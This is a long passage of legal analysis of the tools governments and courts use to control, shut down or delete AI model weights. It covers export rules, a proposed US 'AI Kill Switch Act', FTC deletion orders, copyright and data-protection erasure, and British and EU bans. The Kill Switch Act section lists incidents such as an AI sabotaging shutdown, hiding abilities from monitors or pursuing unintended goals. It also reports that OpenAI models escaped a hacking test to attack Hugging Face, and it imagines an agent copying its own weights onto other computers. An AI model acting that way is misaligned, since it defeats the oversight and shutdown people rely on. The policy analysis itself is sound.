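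The exclusion also covers the first upload. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the regulations do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. A developer might therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign company but not to post them publicly. The Commerce Department used the regulations to restrict a hosted service that Anthropic could turn off at any time, but they give the department little power over an open release, which nobody can reverse.

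The regulations do not specifically address the publication of stolen information. When the Bureau was revising the definition, a commenter pointed out that it did not cover information posted by "someone other than the rightful owner". The Bureau agreed and replied that other laws covered such cases. Another commenter warned of intentional abuse, but the Bureau still confirmed that published technology falls outside the regulations.

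Read literally, export law forbids a thief to sell controlled weights to one foreign laboratory but may allow the thief to publish them for everyone. A court would be reluctant to accept that result. If the thief is a foreigner, the court may be able to avoid it, because taking the weights was already an unauthorised release before any upload. An American employee who copies the file at work and posts it from home has a better defence, at least under export law.

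The Bureau's guidance offers prosecutors limited help. Under the guidance, government-funded research remains subject to the regulations if someone discloses it in breach of a required security review, and a prosecutor could argue that stolen weights deserve the same treatment. But the guidance also allows a researcher to send a conference paper abroad even if releasing it breaks an agreement with a government sponsor, so wrongfully disclosed information does not always stay subject to the regulations.

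People who download the weights later have the strongest claim to the exclusion. They did not steal anything, and the exclusion depends on whether the file is available to the public, not on how it got there. If a court also required the consent of the "rightful owner", it would have to identify the owner of a file that may not have one. The most obvious of the "other laws" is trade secret law, which also stops binding new recipients once a secret is widely known, so both sets of rules tend to stop applying at the same time.

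The Commerce Department could amend the regulation to control the published weights of models above some level of ability. The regulation already controls two kinds of published material: certain encryption software, and computer files posted on the internet that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The amendment would probably face a First Amendment challenge, and it would not affect copies already in use abroad.

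### The control on weights that Washington abandoned

The US government has put model weights on its export control list once. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mainly about chips but also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Published weights stayed exempt. California later adopted the same threshold for its frontier AI statute.

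Accounts of how the rule ended differ. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, while Harvard Law Review dates the rescission to May 2025. Just Security and Mayer Brown are more precise. Just Security describes the May decision as an announcement that the department would rescind the rule, and Mayer Brown calls the result a policy of not enforcing it. The practical effect for a developer is the same, since nobody is enforcing the control on weights. But a government may find it easier to resume enforcing a rule than to reinstate one it has repealed.

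The rule controlled transfers of weights. Fable 5's weights never left the machines that served it, so the rule would not have given Lutnick a firmer basis for cutting off its users. The rule would have been useful against a developer that wanted to send its weights to a data centre abroad, or a thief who sold them to a foreign buyer.

Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could instead use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, for models that meet published technical criteria. Developers could then see in advance whether their models qualified. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

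### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter questioning the June order, has proposed giving the government an express power to shut models down. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill is not law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

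The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. It applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, priced at the going rate for cloud services. A company has duties under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one;
- it makes the system available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism";
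- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or suspend particular accounts. The companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

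To issue an emergency order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
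- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from whatever monitors it or can shut it down;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

A well-founded fear of harm would not be enough. But some covered incidents, such as a model hiding an ability from its monitors, can happen before anyone is hurt.

The definition excludes events during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing, so, oddly, it may not cover the events behind the bill. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the sponsors pointed to the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, and it connects the bill with OpenAI's disclosure that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The Fable 5 jailbreak was a finding by researchers and caused no reported disaster, so it would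 probably not have justified an order. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when they got out. The Secretary could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but nothing in the bill specifies this.

Once an incident occurs, the Secretary can order any action proportionate to it, from suspending one account to shutting the system down. The company must obey as soon as practicable, tell its users as far as it can and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. The penalty for disobeying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing.

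A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Anthropic had much less procedure available in June, when Lutnick set no deadline for reviewing his own decision.

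The bill also requires a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and operating records. Investigators would need them to find out what went wrong, and the company would need them to restart the model if the order turned out to be a mistake. The Secretary could therefore suspend the model under the bill, but would need authority from another law to have its weights destroyed. While the weights are preserved, someone must also keep protecting a dangerous file from theft.

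A company that only publishes weights would appear to fall outside the bill, because it does not provide access through an interface or a hosted service. A regulator might call a download page a "similar mechanism", but the other two examples are ways of using a model that stays on someone else's machines. The definitions may later cover such companies, because the Secretary must revise them within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and one factor to consider is how a system's weights are made available.

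The bill is harder to apply to a company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights. If the company earns enough from the hosted version, it must be able to "shut down such technology". Taken literally, this could require a switch that works on every downloaded copy, which would effectively ban large companies from publishing weights. A court would more likely read the duty as covering only the copies the company itself operates, since nothing else in the bill suggests a ban on open release.

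The bill, like export controls, applies regardless of who owns the weights. A cloud company that earned $500 million from running another developer's open model could receive an order to stop. In theory, so could a thief selling access to stolen weights, though few would earn enough to meet the revenue threshold. The bill's examples of lost control include a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but theft by a person is not itself a covered incident.

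### Chinese open-weight models in American networks

Neither export controls nor the Kill Switch Act would do much about a model that a Chinese company publishes and Americans download. Such models are widely used. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence the day after Lutnick's letter and promoted it as a model customers anywhere could download and run themselves. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents the release as a response to the order. Training such a model takes much longer than a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release.

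The Commerce Department can also restrict foreign technology coming into the United States. Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, lets it block dealings in information and communications technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, if those dealings pose an unacceptable national security risk. China is listed as an adversary. The order covers buying, importing, installing and using the technology, so on its face it could apply to an American company that runs Qwen on its own computers.

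The department used this power against software in 2024, when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus programs to Americans or sending them updates. It did not penalise people who kept using the copies they had. A similar ban on a Chinese model might stop American companies from selling products built on it, but would not remove existing copies.

Ownership might matter here, unlike in the rest of this field. The executive order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and applies to transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If nobody owns the weights of a Qwen model, an American company that downloaded them could argue that no foreign country or national has an interest in them. The government would answer that an interest can be much less than ownership and that Alibaba's licence may be enough. The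 government would probably win this point, because courts have generally read "interest" broadly in sanctions cases.

The government also may not use the 1977 Act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. Legion made a similar argument about Fable 5 in its lawsuit. A free file of numbers that anyone may copy looks more like informational material than a paid service does, but the government could reply that people use weights to run a machine, not to learn from them.

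The Bureau has been slow to use its powers over foreign technology. In October 2025 the chairmen of four congressional committees asked it to act on several sectors, including undersea cables, and at the July hearing a Republican member asked why it had not. American officials have also threatened Chinese AI companies with investigations and sanctions for allegedly distilling American models. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Sanctions could stop Americans from doing business with a developer, but they would not remove its weights from American hard drives.

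### China's plans for its own controls

The Chinese government may also restrict what its developers release. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce was consulting large AI and chip companies about tighter controls. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the talks began in June, cover both open and closed models, and involve Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The mildest option would only require developers to register simple tools, while the strictest would make China's strongest future models unavailable abroad. The government had made no decision and published no rule.

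Chinese regulators could control these models more easily than American regulators could, because the developers are under Chinese jurisdiction. Chinese regulators could block new releases, but a ban would not withdraw the Qwen and GLM models that people abroad already have. It might even make those copies harder to keep safe, because developers could not publish repaired weights abroad either.

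## Orders to delete a model because of how it was trained

A deletion order makes a company erase a model, whereas export controls can only stop the file from crossing a border. American regulators have made companies destroy models because of a wrong committed in training, such as using people's photographs without permission. Whoever seeks such an order needs no rights in the weights. The danger a model poses hardly matters, so a harmless photo sorter may have to be deleted, while a model that helps people build weapons can't be deleted on this ground if its developer obtained the training data lawfully.

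### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, first ordered a company to delete its models in 2019. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that took data from tens of millions of Facebook users under false pretences and trained advertising tools on it.

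The next company was Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs. According to the FTC, Everalbum misled users about whether they could keep their pictures out of its face recognition training, and kept pictures that users thought it had deleted. It used the photographs to train a face recognition model for the app and for business customers. The FTC's 2021 order required it to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data.

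WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app for children called Kurbo. The FTC accused the company of collecting children's information without proper parental consent. In 2022 WW agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any models built with that data.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition bought from outside suppliers to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system was biased and misidentified customers as criminals. The 2024 order required the deletion of customers' photos and videos and any models derived even partly from them.

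The deletion terms for Everalbum and WW covered only what each company held, so Everalbum did not have to recover the model from its business customers. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete the images they had received and anything developed from them. This came close to a recall, but the order bound only Rite Aid. Its suppliers had never agreed to the order, so one that ignored the instruction would not have violated it.

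All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could insist on deletion. Wilf-Townsend thinks the agency can seek deletion through an ordinary injunction, if the balance of interests favours one. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that the relevant section of the FTC Act does not let the agency recover money, but the ruling did not affect forward-looking orders. The FTC has sometimes accepted less than deletion of a model. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant. Amazon kept the models it had already trained and only had to stop using deleted recordings to build or improve others.

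### Destroying a whole model for a little bad data

Wilf-Townsend worries about the FTC's phrase "in whole or in part", which requires a company to destroy a model if any of the training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. He calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using them, or even one blog post, had been unlawful, OpenAI would have to destroy a model that people mostly use for other things, such as translating and writing software.

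FTC officials have defended deletion as a form of disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up the profits of the wrong. But courts limit disgorgement to profits the wrong produced, and the FTC's wording has no such limit. Wilf-Townsend also fears that private claimants would exploit the rule. Anyone with a small but valid claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a settlement far larger than the harm.

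Supporters of the remedy reply that milder penalties have failed. A company that deletes only the data keeps the model it built with that data, and a large company can treat a fine as a business expense. The model may also continue to do harm, for example by revealing its training data. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 training examples word for word from ChatGPT. Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this. He thinks the FTC's orders so far were arguably reasonable, because they seem to have concerned specialised tools that owed much of their value to the unlawful data.

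He thinks a court should first estimate how much of the model's value came from that data. If most of it did, deletion is probably fair. If little of it did, the court should ask whether the developer knew it was breaking the law and whether the model will keep harming the claimant. He compares an innocent developer to someone who accidentally builds slightly over a neighbour's boundary. Courts often let the building stand and award damages if the intrusion is small and removing it would be expensive. A court should also consider other businesses that rely on the model, and cheaper remedies such as further training, output filters or a fee for each infringing output.

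Filters, output reporting and fees are cheaper alternatives to deletion that suit hosted models. Someone running a downloaded copy can remove the filter and is unlikely to report outputs or pay. The case for deletion is therefore stronger when a developer is about to publish its weights, because the alternatives will stop working after publication.

A private claimant who wins a deletion order might not enforce it. Wilf-Townsend expects some claimants to sell the developer permission to keep the model, which he considers fair when their data produced most of its value. Anyone else who wanted the model deleted would have no say in that deal.

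### Impounding and destroying infringing copies

Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 503), a judge can impound allegedly infringing copies, and articles that could be used to reproduce them, while a case is pending. After a final judgment, the Act expressly allows the judge to order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of both. A model might qualify as a copy if it contains a novel, for example, or as an article for making copies if it can reproduce the novel on request.

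A claimant who asks a court to destroy a model needs a copyright in a work used to train it, such as a novel, but not in the weights. Proving infringement does not automatically entitle the claimant to destruction. Courts consider whether the harm is irreparable, whether money would be enough, which side would suffer more and what the public interest requires. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. By early 2024, claimants in four of 16 American copyright suits over generative AI had explicitly requested destruction.

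None of this applies if the copying was fair use, the American exception that allows some unlicensed copying. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that a now-defunct legal research start-up's copying of protected material to build AI training data was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court specified this was not a generative AI case. Fair use was still the central issue in the newspapers' and authors' litigation against OpenAI in November, according to Cooke's *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers* (2026).

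Claimants may also settle without requiring the developer to delete the model. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but not the models it had trained.

### Whether weights contain the works used in training

Courts in London and Munich have considered whether a model is, or contains, a copy of the works used to train it.

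| | Getty v. Stability AI | GEMA v. OpenAI | GEMA v. Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court and date | High Court, London, November 2025 | Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | Munich Regional Court, July 2026 |
| Works | Photographs | Lyrics of nine songs | Five pieces of music and one chorus |
| Evidence of copies in the weights | None; Getty argued that it did not need any | Simple prompts produced the lyrics | Prompts containing the lyrics produced similar music |
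| Finding | The model is not an infringing copy | The models contain copies | The models contain copies |
| Order about the model | None | Ban on reproducing the lyrics in the model | Ban on storing the music in a model in Germany, or offering such a model there |
| Appeal | Due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026 | Under appeal | Not final when issued |

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over its image model, Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still claimed that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so a weights file could qualify.

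Getty still lost because the judge found that a model that had never contained an infringing copy could not be one, even if its developer had used infringing copies to train it. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the judge's reasoning that an article stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the issue could affect AI models and software generally. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. A win for Getty could affect many holders of the weights, because the British copyright statute lets a court order anyone who has an infringing copy in the course of a business to hand it over, even if they did not know it was infringing. The court can then have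 the copy destroyed. This power would not cover people who keep a copy at home for private use.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had better evidence against OpenAI, because simple prompts produced the lyrics. The Munich court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and so contained copies of them. OpenAI relied on a European exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. According to PwC's *LG München*, a German summary, the court refused to extend the exception to models that store the works themselves, because this threatens authors' income, while merely extracting information from the works does authors little harm.

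The evidence against Suno, an American music-generator company, was more complicated. According to the Munich court's judgment (LG München I, 2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, title and style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 times for each of the other songs. GEMA then submitted the outputs that most clearly resembled the originals.

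Suno's generator makes two recordings per prompt, so the "Atemlos" example may be the closest match among about 350 recordings. That makes it weaker evidence of memorisation than a match on the first attempt, although chance is unlikely to reproduce a long melody. GEMA could have strengthened its case by entering lyrics from songs outside Suno's training data and checking how often similar tunes appeared. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's requests for expert evidence. They reasoned that a copy need not be exact, and that a model can hold a song in its probabilities much as an MP3 file holds one in compressed form.

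The Suno judgment does not order the company to destroy its models, but Suno can hardly keep using them unchanged in Germany. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or, alternatively, detention. A filter that blocked the songs would leave them in the weights, and moving the weights to servers abroad would not satisfy the ban on offering the model in Germany. Suno would have to obtain a licence, retrain the model without the songs or withdraw it from the country.

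The British and German rulings reached different results, but both treat a model that contains a copy as capable of infringing. They differ mainly in their facts. The London court found that the model before it stored no copies, while the Munich court thought it had evidence of storage. The Munich court also accepted that not all models memorise their training data. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided the question. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that the court's adviser, in a pending case about Google's Gemini, has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers. A ruling about answers, however, might not settle whether a model's weights contain copies.

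### How unowned weights can infringe someone else's copyright

Under the Munich rulings, a weights file may have no human author, and therefore no copyright of its own, yet still contain an infringing copy of somebody else's song.

Copyright law requires originality from an author but not from an infringer. Copying a protected work without permission is enough to infringe, even if the copying takes no creativity, as with a photocopier. American law defines a copy as a material object from which a person can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with the aid of a machine. Model weights may meet that definition if a computer can use them to print a novel, even though nobody can read the novel by looking at the weights.

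In *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024), Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi describe training as a kind of compression that preserves some works much better than others. They tested a Llama 3 model with the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue", and gave each later word more than 0.9. The model had almost certainly memorised the sentence, because these words would otherwise be unlikely to follow one another.

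The same model can't have memorised everything, because by their figures its training data would take up about 230 times as much space as its weights. Most works probably left only faint traces in the weights, if any, so their authors would have no claim that the weights contain a copy. Franceschelli and colleagues go further and suggest that the weights may be a derivative work (a new version based on earlier works) even where the result differs substantially from the originals. A court might doubt this, because copyright does not cover the general patterns and facts that a model learns from a text.

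An author whose book the model has memorised may have more power over the weights than the company that paid to train them. But the author does not own the weights either. The author's right covers only the book, so a developer that removes the book from the model can keep the rest. If thousands of authors have similar claims, settling with one does not protect the developer from the others.

### Erasure under data protection law

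Data protection regulators can act even if no one holds a copyright or brings a claim. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets each national regulator ban the processing of personal data or order its erasure. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a regulator can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if the person concerned has not asked for it. Britain kept very similar powers after leaving the EU.

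The European Data Protection Board, which brings these national regulators together, says in Opinion 28/2024 that if a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, a regulator can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the regulator can order erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. The regulator may also consider that the developer could retrain the model. The Board therefore treats deleting the model as a last resort, not an automatic consequence of using unlawfully processed data.

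As in copyright, much depends on what the weights contain. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it by asking questions, is insignificant. The regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board wants each model examined separately. It rejected a general rule like the one Hamburg's regulator had argued for a few months earlier, that large language models contain no personal data because they store only fragments of words and the relations between them. The Board's position is sounder, because researchers have extracted a lot of text from models.

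The Board then distinguishes three situations:

- If the same company trains and uses a model that still contains personal data, the regulator must decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the use unlawful.
- If a different company uses the model, that company should make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The check should cover the source of the data and whether a court or regulator has found a breach.
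- If the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the unlawful training does not affect its later use. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data that users put in.

The second situation matters most for downstream copies. A business that downloads a model containing personal data has its own duties under the GDPR, and a regulator can order it to stop even if the developer has disappeared. But the GDPR excludes purely personal and household activity, so it generally would not cover a hobbyist who keeps the weights at home for private use.

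The opinion guides regulators but is not itself an order. Regulators have often preferred narrower measures than deletion. Ireland's regulator asked for the opinion after taking the social network X to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed in 2024 to stop using the disputed posts for training, and Grok stayed in service.

### What the orders can do about published copies

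Wilf-Townsend notes that an order for Meta to delete Llama would not bind the many people who have downloaded it, because court orders usually bind only the parties. American injunctions can also cover people who knowingly help a party to disobey, but not someone who downloaded the weights before the order and acts independently.

The FTC could require a developer to warn known recipients, as it did with Rite Aid. A recipient who used the model deceptively could face a separate FTC case. Merely having a copy of a model that someone else trained unlawfully is much less likely to be an unfair or deceptive practice.

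Copyright gives the owner of a memorised work a claim against people who download the weights, as well as against the developer. Downloading the weights makes another copy of the work, which can infringe even if the downloader never accepted a licence or knew about the problem. The owner could therefore sue a downloader and ask for that person's copy to be destroyed, unless the copying was fair use. The owner can also send takedown notices to hosting sites without having to prove a copyright in the weights, as the developer would. German law also lets the owner require an infringer to recall infringing copies or remove them from distribution, if this is proportionate.

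Data protection law deals with recipients more systematically. A developer that must erase personal data must normally tell everyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to tell other organisations using the data that the person concerned wants all copies erased. These duties could require a developer to post a warning on the model's download page and write to known business users.

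The laws also differ on fine-tuned versions. The FTC's wording covers any model that a company developed even partly from the unlawful data, so a company under such an order could not keep its model by fine-tuning it. Under copyright and data protection law, someone with a fine-tuned version can argue that its weights no longer contain the song or the personal details. Light fine-tuning is unlikely to remove them reliably, but the claimant or regulator may have to test each version separately.

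A judge might hesitate to order the destruction of a developer's copy when thousands of others would survive. Wilf-Townsend writes that deletion would do little for the claimant, but that refusing it would reward the developer for spreading the model and making the harm worse. He suggests damages as one alternative and doubts that individual lawsuits can deal with the harms of open-weight models at all. Damages require only that the developer still exists and can pay, but Cambridge Analytica, for example, had already gone bankrupt when the FTC ordered it to delete its models.

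## Bans on possession, seizure of copies and constitutional limits

Unlike a deletion order, a criminal ban on possession binds everyone in the country, including people no regulator has identified. Anyone who knowingly keeps a banned file commits an offence, however they got it, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show who owns it. Legislators rarely ban the possession of information, but Britain has done so for a narrow class of AI models, while the European Union and some American states have banned supply and certain uses.

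### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

British law already forbids making or possessing sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, but it did not cover the models that offenders adapt to make them. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that offenders train ordinary image models further on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered an anonymous web page with links to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims.

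The Crime and Policing Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating these images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing includes a program, "information in electronic form" and a service. Weights are information in electronic form, so a court would not need to decide whether they are goods, articles or software. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) contains very similar offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

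The prosecution must prove that someone made or adapted the model for this use, not just that it can produce such images. According to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers, but the Act gives them no exemption. The developer of a general image model is safe because it made the model for other purposes. Someone who strips every safeguard from an image model is harder to classify, because they have adapted it, but not necessarily for this use. A prosecutor would look for evidence of purpose in the training images, the file's name or how the uploader advertised the model.

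If a model meets this test, so does every exact copy, because the test depends on why someone made or adapted the model, not why its current holder wants it. The offence may also cover the small add-on files that adjust a general model's weights. These files do nothing by themselves, but the Act includes things made for "facilitating" the creation of images.

A defendant has to prove any defence they rely on. The main ones are that:

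- someone sent them the generator without being asked, and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time;
- they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect;
- they were preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or acting for criminal proceedings;
- they were acting for the intelligence agencies, or for the online safety work of Ofcom, the communications regulator.

The first two defences do not help someone who made a generator. The Act also has no general defence for research. A university team collecting these models to study them would have to argue that it was preventing crime, or get permission under a separate part of the Act, which lets the government authorise organisations to possess them for testing.

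A hosting site that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. A charity or a member of the public can therefore pressure a host to remove a file by telling it what the file is, without claiming copyright.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Anyone sentenced to at least a year in England, Wales or Scotland, or at least six months in Northern Ireland, must also register with the police as a sex offender. The offence covers acts by British citizens and companies abroad. Managers who consent to a company's offence are also guilty.

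The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 255* (2026) lets the government set most starting dates, and the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only certain provisions began in June. When the offence takes effect, people who already have these models will have to delete them or risk prosecution, so the ban will have much the same effect as a deletion order addressed to everyone. After a conviction, an English court can also deprive the offender of the computer that held the file.

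The police still have to find the file. The same Act lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains abuse material. The officers' software takes about 15 seconds to check for images already in a police database. A similar check could recognise exact copies of known models, but it would miss altered versions and any copy on a computer that stays at home.

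### The European ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this ban, which covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but does not mention possession.

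A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make these images. It also does so if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make them with the system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make them. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

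The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely much on filters. The recitals list several safeguards, including cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. These two methods shape the weights, so their effects remain when someone downloads the model. A filter that users can remove by deleting a line of code is probably inadequate, because the developer can foresee its removal and removing it is hardly a significant modification. Extensive fine-tuning is more likely to count as one, and the person who does it and publishes the resulting system may then be the responsible provider.

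A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The recitals take into account how the provider released the system, for example as open source. An open-weight developer might therefore only have to publish a safer version and warn users.

The ban applies to AI systems, so someone who posts only a weights file can argue that the file is not a system. The ban also mostly doesn't cover home users, because they are not deployers. A hobbyist who creates fake nude images at home may break national criminal law, especially by sharing them, but does not break this ban. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European civil society groups, objects that legislators rushed the prohibitions and that companies can still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

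Britain has taken a similar approach to nudification tools. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) creates an offence of making or supplying tools for producing fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on it. The offence does not cover possession, so Britain's possession ban applies only to generators of child abuse images.

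### American laws on gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files from which anyone with a 3D printer can make a plastic pistol that police cannot trace. People downloaded its first design, released in May 2013, about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department, citing export controls, had it taken down. The company and the government settled their dispute in 2018, and several states then tried to block the files.

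In July 2018, New Jersey's Attorney General threatened to sue Defense Distributed over its files for 3D-printed guns. The company took the files off its website and began mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November the state made it a crime to distribute such files "by any means, including the Internet" to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Delaware later passed a similar law. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, traces the litigation that followed.

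| | British image-generator offence | EU nudification ban | New Jersey gun-file law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Things made or adapted to create sexual images of children | AI systems that create those images, or intimate images of real people without consent | Digital instructions for 3D-printing guns or their parts |
| Supply | Banned | Banned if the provider intends this use, or can foresee it and lacks adequate safeguards | Banned if the recipient is in New Jersey and unlicensed |
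| Possession | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Use | Making the images is already a crime | Banned for deployers who use the system to make the images | Unlicensed people may not print guns |

Whether New Jersey's law bars sharing a file depends on who receives it. Defense Distributed has published the files online again since 2020, but it screens visitors and refuses to send the files to people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. A legislature could similarly restrict a dangerous model to licensed laboratories. That would work while the developer delivered every copy itself, but not after somebody posted the weights on a site that did not screen visitors.

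### Deleting files on other people's computers

American courts have sometimes authorised the FBI to delete software from thousands of computers without first asking the owners. In early 2021, hackers broke into email servers running Microsoft Exchange and left behind web shells, small programs that let them keep sending commands to the servers. The FBI obtained a warrant from a federal court in Texas. It then sent commands through the web shells on hundreds of American servers, making the servers delete the shells. It did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malware.

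In January 2025 the Justice Department announced a second, larger operation, in which the FBI had removed PlugX, spyware used by hackers working for the Chinese government, from about 4,258 computers in the United States. Infected computers regularly contacted a server whose address was written into the malware. French police and a French security company, Sekoia, had gained access to that server and discovered that the server could send PlugX a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it would not damage anything else, and obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania.

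Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure normally lets a judge authorise searches only in the judge's own district. Since December 2016, it has also let a single judge authorise officers to search computers remotely, and to seize or copy the information on them, even outside that district. This applies if someone has used technology to conceal where the computers are, or if officers are investigating criminal damage to computers in five or more districts.

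The second situation covers malware, because the owners of infected computers are victims, but not someone who deliberately downloaded a model, because that person's computer is undamaged. If that person used software to hide their location, the first situation might apply, but officers would still need good reason to believe that the file was evidence of a crime, illegal to possess or used in a crime. An open-weight model is none of these merely because someone has it. Officers would have a better basis if the weights had been leaked, because knowingly possessing a stolen trade secret can be a federal crime. The rule would also apply if an AI agent broke into computers in several states and copied its own weights onto them, because the owners of those computers would be victims.

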